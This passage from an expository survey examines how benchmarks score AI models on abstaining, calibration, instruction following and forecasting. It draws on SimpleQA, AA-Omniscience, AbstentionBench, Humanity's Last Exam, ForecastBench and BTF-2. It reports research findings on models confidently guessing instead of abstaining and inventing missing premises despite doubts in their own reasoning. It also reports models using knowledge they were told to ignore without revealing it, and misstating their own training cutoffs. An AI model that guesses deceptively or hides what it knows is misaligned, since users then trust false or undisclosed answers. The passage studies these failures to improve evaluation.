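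The experiment shows what a developer trying to maximize scores would do, but not that grading caused models to guess in the first place. Developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess. The incentive to guess is real, but developers evidently still have considerable control over how often their models do it.

### Counting wrong answers separately

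To see those differences, a test has to distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong and a second person independently arrived at the reference answer. A language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer is graded incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a reply names the wrong footballer and adds "I am not totally sure".

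The headline number is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those attempted. For $N$ questions, $A$ attempts and $C$ right answers it comes to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N+A}.$$

One more guess, with probability $p$ of being correct, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. It therefore raises the F-score, $F$, whenever $p$ is above $F/2$, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct. Wei and colleagues knew from Kalai that the F-score rewards some guessing, and they suggested penalizing errors instead. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 1 to their 2024 results.

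| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o answered almost every question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct answers was 9 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 25 points lower. It therefore ranks below GPT-4o by F-score but well above it when wrong answers are penalized.

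AA-Omniscience makes that penalty its main score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs it, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent writes them from authoritative sources and filters out the ambiguous and the easy. The models have no web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then counts the correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and unattempted ($a$) answers:

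$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. When the test came out in November 2025, three of 36 models had an index above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines the launch figures with results from four later Artificial Analysis leaderboards: the *AA-Omniscience* board from the time of GPT-5.5, a slightly older one for the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one that followed GPT-6 Astra, and the current *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The boards give accuracy and the index. The other two columns are calculated from these with the formulas, so rounding can change the hallucination rates by a few points.

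| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 49 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 57 | 67 |

For GPT-5, the launch paper gives the hallucination rate, and the index is computed. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the last row understates the progress.

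A more accurate model has fewer questions left to get wrong, and the leading models' share of wrong answers has fallen as their accuracy has risen. But models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many wrong answers they give. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are two points apart in accuracy and 15 points apart in wrong answers. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5 but had a slightly higher hallucination rate. On the leaderboard before version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, which was more accurate.

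The gap is wider still among the newest models. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current board, yet it answers wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon. Neither is in the top three on the index, where third place is 64, and with a 4% hallucination rate that means they get at most about 66% right. Which of these is preferable depends on the cost of an error. At a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that with only 50% of its answers correct. (Fable might of course abstain more if the prompt named the higher penalty.)

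Anthropic's safeguards make the Fable models refuse some questions about biology and cybersecurity. These refusals are not evidence of what the model knows, but without a rule for handling them, a grader could easily count them as admissions of not knowing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Artificial Analysis handled them for Fable 5. When the model declined, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the published score combined the two models' results. The current entries for Fable 5.2 also carry the label "Default Fallback".

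Kalai and colleagues asked for penalties for wrong answers in the rankings that people look at, and this has partly happened. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its general Intelligence Index and removed three tests, of general knowledge, competition mathematics and coding.

### Abstaining too often

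A model that answers "I don't know" to every question on AA-Omniscience scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. They reply that no real model behaves this way, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. A better reply now is that zero is far below the leading score of 67.

The objection has more force against the hallucination rate, because a model that never answered would rank first with 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by today's standards, currently ranks third on this measure. It is unlikely to know much about law or medicine, but it rarely gives a wrong answer. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

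In the SimpleQA table, Claude 3 Haiku skipped three quarters of the questions and got most of the rest wrong. At a penalty of 1 it still ranks above GPT-4o, which answered more than seven times as many questions correctly. Both scores are negative, so a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good would be better off using neither model. Without the safeguard, each of the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 also scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

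I don't think this counts against penalties, because they also discourage needless caution. A model forgoes a full point for each right answer it withholds. But penalties can't rank models for users with different stakes, which requires separate counts of right, wrong and unattempted answers.

### Confidence stated beside the answer

Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for abstaining, but it asks for a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects, most of them at graduate level or beyond. The score for confidence is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. With the bins of the ECE formula it is

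$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar y_b - \bar p_b)^2},$$

usually multiplied by 100. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so on the same bins the result is never below the ECE. A model that states 100% every time has an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, which makes a handy reference point.

At launch, GPT-4o got 2.7% right with a calibration error of 89, and o3-mini got 13.4% right with an error of 80. These results come partly from how the organizers chose the questions. Contributors first tried each question on several frontier models, and a question generally went forward only if the models failed. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions to which it gives 80% confidence. If contributors submit only the ones it missed, it will get none of them right while still giving 80% confidence, and will look severely overconfident. The effect should be weaker for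 later models that played no part in the filtering.

An encyclopedia article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from February 2026. The last column adds the reference point.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

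Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the four models and also the closest to claiming certainty about everything, which fits Dai and Wang's finding that it stated a confidence of exactly 100 on most questions. But it also led the spring AA-Omniscience rankings because it abstained more readily than GPT-5.5. The questions differ, but it seems that a model can be fairly good at declining to answer and still overstate its confidence in the answers it gives.

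On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* board in August 2025, the top model got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50. On the current Scale Labs board, the top model gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. The lower error is not clear evidence of better calibration, because the room for error also shrank. The reference point, 100 minus accuracy, fell from 75 to 45, and the new leader is closer to it than the old one was. Just below the current leader, two models with almost the same accuracy (46.5% and 46.4%) have errors of 20 and 51.

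Mistakes in the answer key make these figures less reliable. The research group FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as confidently wrong. The organizers have since published a corrected version, which they updated in September 2026.

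### Questions that have no answer

In all three of these tests, every question has an answer that somebody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses questions where a definite reply would be a mistake however much the model knew. The question about the dog, which gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, comes from this paper. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted the information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science problems.

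A small language model judges whether each reply abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, with precision as a check on models that abstain from everything:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{questions that call for abstention}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}.$$

Precision was generally high, meaning that when models abstained, they were usually right to. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did little better than small ones. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had about the same average recall as the 8-billion-parameter version.

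The result that drew most attention came from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the training had raised accuracy. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

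Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, imitating example answers and learning from preferences, mostly improved abstention, except where context was missing. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, made it worse. The reward may be the cause, because it gives credit only for right answers, as does the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues describe.

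The models' reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall, without much loss of precision, by adding a system prompt that lists the situations in which to abstain. They doubt that the prompt repairs the underlying reasoning, but the improvement suggests that models fail to abstain partly because they don't treat abstaining as part of the task.

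It is hard to say whether this still holds. The 24% comes from two open models from early 2025, and there seem to be no published AbstentionBench results for the frontier models of 2026. The nearest current evidence is HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. Scale Labs lists Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, so the best models now do this often but far from always. Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4% shows that a current frontier model can abstain a great deal, but it was measured on factual questions that the model may not know the answer to, rather than questions that are missing information. Neither result compares a model before and after reasoning training, so neither overturns the finding.

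### When "I don't know" has to be a number

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it is asked, so a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would decline nearly all of them and be useless for forecasting. A model can earn credit on AA-Omniscience by abstaining when in doubt, but a forecaster has to express that doubt as a probability, because the user wants to know how unsure to be. Forecasting tests also need a rule for missing forecasts, since a forecaster can improve its average score by skipping the hard questions.

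The two kinds of test are closer than they look. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty for errors is equivalent to a reward for abstaining: a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Take a model that states a probability $p$, and suppose that it answers whenever $p$ is above $t$ and abstains otherwise. Let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

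$$\int_0^p y\,dt + \int_p^1 t\,dt = py + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1 + y - (p-y)^2}{2}.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated probability, and it is minus half the Brier penalty. Brier scoring is therefore the same as running the abstention test at every threshold at once. For any user, the forecast determines whether to answer or abstain once we know how much harm an error would do them.

A model that does not know the answer should usually state the base rate rather than 50%, but models do not always find the base rate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the confidence of fifteen models and one human tester. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score (0.103, where lower is better), and the human came close to that score (0.105) with only 70.5% right. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four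 options and always stating 25%. The largest errors came from questions that the test classes as unknowable. On these, the models treated their answers as guesses and stated 25%, the test's equivalent of "I don't know", although they were right far more often than that. This would look like modesty on a test that allows abstentions, but in a forecast it discards information that the model had.

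## Whether models deliver the forecast they were asked for

A forecast must give a usable number for the right question before anyone can score it. A model asked for the chance of a recession by December may write three paragraphs of analysis without a number, or give the chance of a recession by the following June. These are failures of instruction following, which is a separate property from accuracy and calibration.

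### Constraints a program can check

General tests of instruction following add a constraint to an ordinary request and check whether the reply meets it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, IFEval, which has around 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words. A short program can check such a constraint, so the test needs no human judge. It soon became too easy, and by 2025 even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%.

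Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 types. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new ones. One requires two statements for every question in the reply, which a program can check by counting the sentences of each kind. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

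Their training experiment shows that instruction following can improve substantially without gains in general knowledge or mathematics. They took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its preference training and rewarded it whenever a program confirmed that it had met a constraint. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slipped from 68.7 to 66.4 and its score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 83.2. Its score for open-ended answers fell further, from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, for instance when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice.

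*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores content as well as form. The models it tests draft a document under constraints that apply either to single sections or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 with constraints on sections and 0.71 with constraints on the whole text. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, scored only 0.59 with constraints on sections but matched GPT-5.5 with constraints on the whole text, where Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65. A language model judged the content and agreed only moderately with human judges, so small gaps mean little. Still, the ranking changes so much with the kind of instruction that a general test is weak evidence of how a model will handle a forecasting task.

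### What a forecasting task asks for

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that also runs tournaments for bots, gives its own bots a standard prompt. The prompt includes the resolution criteria, the exact rules for what counts as a "yes", and a statement that they have not yet been met. The model must end its reply with "Probability: ZZ%" so that a program can find the number.

Entrants to ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, download 500 questions at midnight and have until the end of that day to upload their forecasts, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. The other half come from datasets, such as economic statistics, and can each require up to eight forecasts with different end dates. A complete file can therefore hold 2,250 probabilities.

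A complete file can still contain little forecasting by the model. ForecastBench shows tournament entrants a recent market price for each market question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The rules allow such copying. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so on average their adjustments made the price less accurate.

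### The price of a missing forecast

To stop entrants gaining from skipped questions, benchmarks usually fill each gap with 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. For a model that answers a share $c$ of the questions with an average Brier score of $b$, the overall score is

$$c\,b + 0.25\,(1-c).$$

A model that scores 0.20 on the 80% of questions it answers therefore gets an overall score of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.21. Training can close such gaps. In a case described later, it raised the share of questions answered from 79% to about 100%.

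This rule keeps the Brier score proper, because a blank answer counts as a forecast of 50%. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 90% chance, skipping the question adds 0.16 to its expected penalty, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. A calibrated forecaster never lowers its expected penalty by skipping, but a very overconfident one can. If it says 95% for events that happen half the time, its average Brier score on them is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if it leaves them blank.

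ForecastBench was at first more lenient on market questions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) filled in missing forecasts on these questions with the crowd's forecast on the due date. They admitted that this might seem too generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the market websites. Dominus reports that, across 3,175 resolved market questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.077, and 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. Under the original rule, most entries could have improved their market scores by submitting nothing. By August 2026, according to Dominus, ForecastBench filled in missing forecasts with 50% and required 95% coverage for a place on the leaderboard.

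Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecast with those of other entrants on the same question. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points per question, but Atlas answered 290 of the 297 questions and came second, while Chestnut answered 228 and came fifth. Another bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions. Metaculus defends the rule by arguing that a high average over a few questions may be luck. Because the ranking depends on how many questions a bot answers as well as its skill, the averages are also needed to judge which bot forecasts best.

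### Telling a model to forget

Forecasting tests are slow when researchers have to wait for events to happen. Asking about past events is much quicker, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Some researchers have therefore told models to use only what was known before a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow that instruction. The researchers gave nine models about 200 questions that had resolved before the earliest training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) and about 275 that resolved after the latest one. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The researchers reasoned that models able to do this should perform equally well on both sets.

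The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score. The remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

This comparison is difficult to interpret because a model that truly forecast as if it were January 2023 would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones. It might do worse on the newer questions even if it followed the instruction perfectly. The human scores do not show whether the longer horizon matters, because people made those forecasts soon after each question opened.

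Better evidence comes from two models that answered the same questions about events in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had 0.204. On questions about events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). This is only one pair of models, but the obvious explanation for DeepSeek's better score on the 2024 questions is that its training data included the outcomes.

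Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to later events, yet their gap was 0.097. Sometimes a model used later events openly, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress.

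Models do better when the prompt asks them to say so if they don't know something. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, needed the training cutoffs of three models whose developers do not publish them. It asked each model about events with known dates, told it to answer UNKNOWN if it would otherwise have to guess, and used the last month the model still got right as its estimated cutoff. All three named the older events and declined the later ones, which put their cutoffs at about June, July and November 2025. When asked directly for their cutoffs, two of the models gave dates that were months off, and the third never answered.

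A model can say UNKNOWN when it fails to recall an event, but an instruction does not remove an event from what it has learned. The probe may also miss knowledge that is too weak for the model to recall. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but it answered none of five questions about that month's events correctly and did not correctly name the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast can benefit from knowledge that never appears in the model's text. FutureSearch therefore looked for other signs of such knowledge before it published Opus 5's score on questions asked as of late April and May. The model was not unusually certain, and its lead over other models was no larger on the questions that resolved soonest after its training.

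### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors are detectable without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it will not, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind. The table shows four of them and how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke each one. The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, first for questions from forecasting sites and then for questions written from news articles.

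| Rule | Broken by o1-mini (forecasting sites) | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of A and of not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same chance | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

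To measure how serious a contradiction is, the researchers treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The market they assume pays according to the log score. A trader who moves the price of an event from $f$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log f$ if it happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-f)$ if it does not. Suppose the model gives A a probability of $f$ and not-A a probability of $g$, and the trader moves these prices to $p$ and $1-p$. The trader's total profit is

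$$\log\frac{p^2}{f(1-g)} \;\text{ if A happens,} \qquad \log\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-f)\,g} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, and it is then

$$-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\right).$$

The profit is zero when $f + g = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for breaking a rule. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%.

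Forecasters with more contradictions generally had worse Brier scores. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities predicted those scores best, while violations of the rule about opposites predicted them poorly on news questions. One likely reason is that a forecaster can obey the rules about opposites and wordings by always giving 50%. This breaks the conditional rule, which requires a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both events happening together, where the forecaster would give 0.5. These results come from a few models from 2024, so the correlations may not hold for current ones.

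Paleka and colleagues tried to repair the contradictions with a program that gave GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed more closely. The adjusted answers broke the targeted rules less often, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. The checks can show that something is wrong with a set of forecasts without showing which numbers to change.

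A small test in 2026 applied the same idea to facts about birds. It asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for low, middle and high estimates of the size of a genus, family or order. A genus cannot be larger than the family that contains it, nor a family larger than its order. Each question had its own session, so a model could not look back at earlier answers to keep them consistent. Some models contradicted themselves, whether or not their estimates were close to the truth, but the test had too few questions to rank the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 would have been a seventh model, but it refused to answer on biosafety grounds. A benchmark would have to treat such refusals as missing forecasts.

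### What mistakes cost in tournaments

In live tournaments, failures of this kind can lose more points than ordinary errors of judgement. The winner of the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament averaged 19 peer points per question. Jan Flatley-Feldman, whose nostreambot was the highest-placed open-source entry, has described losing 80 points on a single question because of a units mistake. Missing ten questions meant losing about 150 points, roughly the margin between first and second place that spring.

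Another common mistake is to treat an open question as settled. A bot may find a news report of a similar event and forecast nearly 100%, although the question is whether it will happen again. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers Spring 2026*, one developer reported losing 90 points by not telling the bot to assume that the event had not happened yet. Another traced their worst result, almost twice as bad as the next worst, to a similar omission. Metaculus's standard prompt guards against this mistake by stating that the question's criteria have not been met.

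Running a model several times does not protect against a misread question if every run misreads it in the same way. The developer who lost the 90 points also found that the same bad assumption about the resolution criteria appeared in all of the bot's supposedly independent forecasts.

Other failures came from the scaffold, the program around the model. One developer's largest source of errors was the step that extracts the number from the model's reply. Another developer told the bot not to forecast when its research was too thin, and thinks the resulting gaps contributed to a fall from 20th place to about 63rd, though the bot had also changed in several other ways. A third added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions. The bot then submitted 50% for the remaining questions without any warning. On ForecastBench, that would have scored the same as leaving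 them blank. Under peer scoring it can be worse, because a blank adds no points, while 50% loses points whenever the other entrants are confident and right.

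## Calibration and accuracy scored apart on the same forecasts

Most forecasting leaderboards rank models by one overall score, which combines calibration and discrimination. Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which FutureSearch released in April 2026, scores them separately for several agents forecasting the same events.

BTF-2 is a pastcasting benchmark, in which models forecast events that have already resolved, without access to later information. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,417 yes/no questions. An automated system wrote them in autumn 2025 about events due by the end of that year, such as whether Nigeria's university lecturers would call a nationwide strike of at least a week. FutureSearch saved thousands of web pages for each question in advance, about 15 million documents in all. The models search these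 pages instead of the live web, so FutureSearch can repeat the test under the same conditions.

The agents ran on four frontier models of early 2026 whose training data ended before October 2025. (Claude Opus 4.7, with data up to January 2026, appeared to know about later events.) Each agent received a short prompt without forecasting advice, had up to ten rounds to search and read pages, and then gave a probability. FutureSearch also entered its own forecaster, which combines several agent runs.

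| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's ensemble | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The calibration column is the miscalibration term of Murphy's decomposition, and refinement is another name for resolution. The third term, uncertainty, is 0.273 × 0.727 = 0.198, because FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the questions resolved "yes". For GPT-5.4, the sum is 0.198 + 0.010 − 0.056 = 0.152, which matches the table. The sums for Gemini and the ensemble also match, while those for Opus and Grok are 0.002 and 0.003 too low. Small discrepancies are normal, because the formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are equal, and FutureSearch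 used ten bins. Grok's row also covers only 1,300 of the 1,367 questions, because the agent failed on the rest for technical reasons.

### A well-calibrated agent in last place

Grok's agent was the least accurate of the five but the second best calibrated. The missing questions do not explain its low accuracy, since Opus was ahead by 0.033 on the questions Grok answered. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who always forecasts the base rate for rain. The comparison is a little unfair, because such a meteorologist would have zero refinement, and Grok had about half as much as the best agent.

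Perfect recalibration would lower Grok's Brier score only from 0.165 to 0.162, and Grok would still rank last. Even Gemini, the worst calibrated, would improve by only 0.012. Refinement differs by 0.042 between the top and bottom of the table, so ranking the agents by refinement gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

However, these small numbers are averages of squared gaps, and the gaps themselves are larger. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so Gemini's stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for Grok. This difference may matter more to someone who takes the probabilities at face value than it appears to from the Brier scores.

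Calibration also matters more between agents that are close in accuracy. Opus leads Gemini by 0.011, and about half of that lead comes from calibration. A plain average of four agent runs (two of Opus, one each of Gemini and GPT-5.4) had a refinement of 0.081, the same as FutureSearch's ensemble, but its calibration was 0.007 and its Brier score 0.125. Nearly all of the ensemble's advantage over the plain average therefore comes from calibration, which is unsurprising because the ensemble includes an adjustment of the probabilities based on past calibration curves.

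*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agents against prediction markets, applies the same decomposition to beating a market. If the market is well calibrated, an agent's lead over it is roughly the agent's extra resolution minus its miscalibration. An agent with slightly better resolution than the market can therefore still lose to it if its miscalibration is larger than that advantage.

### The same models with the same evidence

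It would be natural to conclude that Grok is a well-calibrated model, but a second experiment points the other way. Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research summaries, which FutureSearch had gathered earlier from the live web, and did not let them search further. The table compares the results with those from the models' own research. (Its figures for own research come from the full set of questions, or 1,300 for Grok, so some differ slightly from those above.)

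| Model | Calibration, own research | Calibration, supplied research | Refinement, own research | Refinement, supplied research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

With the supplied research, Grok became much better at telling events apart and much worse calibrated. The Brier score's terms for discrimination and calibration error both rose by 0.017 and cancelled out, so the overall score (0.165 before, 0.163 after) showed little of either change.

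GPT-5.4 is an even clearer exception to the idea that miscalibration barely worsens Brier scores. Given the same evidence, it separated events that happened from those that didn't about as well as Gemini did, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.156 against 0.141. Calibration accounts for almost all of this gap. The 0.012 limit on how much miscalibration adds to the Brier score therefore holds only for agents that do their own research, and in this experiment the limit is more than twice as high.

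Liptay and colleagues do not know why calibration got worse. A bias towards "yes" may be part of the reason. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) introduced the 1,499 questions from which FutureSearch selected BTF-2, and tested older models on them in a similar way. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only about 29% of the events happened. The miscalibration term is at least the square of this difference, so a bias of 8 points makes it at least 0.006 and a bias of 13 points makes it at least 0.017.

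Refinement seems to depend heavily on research. Opus lost refinement when it could not search for itself, while Grok gained from reading what another system had found. Results from other benchmarks are consistent with this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and Opus 4.6 beat the base rate by only 0.024. On BTF-2, with search, it beat the base rate by about 0.07, though the questions were different. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 287 questions as of July 2026. Models that read more pages per question gained more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

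### Too few agents for a correlation

Grok's result shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate, but it doesn't show whether the two usually go together. In the main BTF-2 table, the rank correlation between calibration and Brier score is 0.3, but with five agents, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Such a figure changes easily. Bosse and colleagues also tested five forecasters, using models from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, and the more accurate ones were usually better calibrated. The one exception was GPT-5 Mini, which was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but less accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and calibration was 0.9. These results alone would suggest that calibration and accuracy improve together.

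Some of the calibration scores in BTF-2 are also too close to rank with confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a score above zero, because observed frequencies vary by chance. With $N$ independent events and true frequencies $q_k$ in the bins, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k q_k(1-q_k),$$

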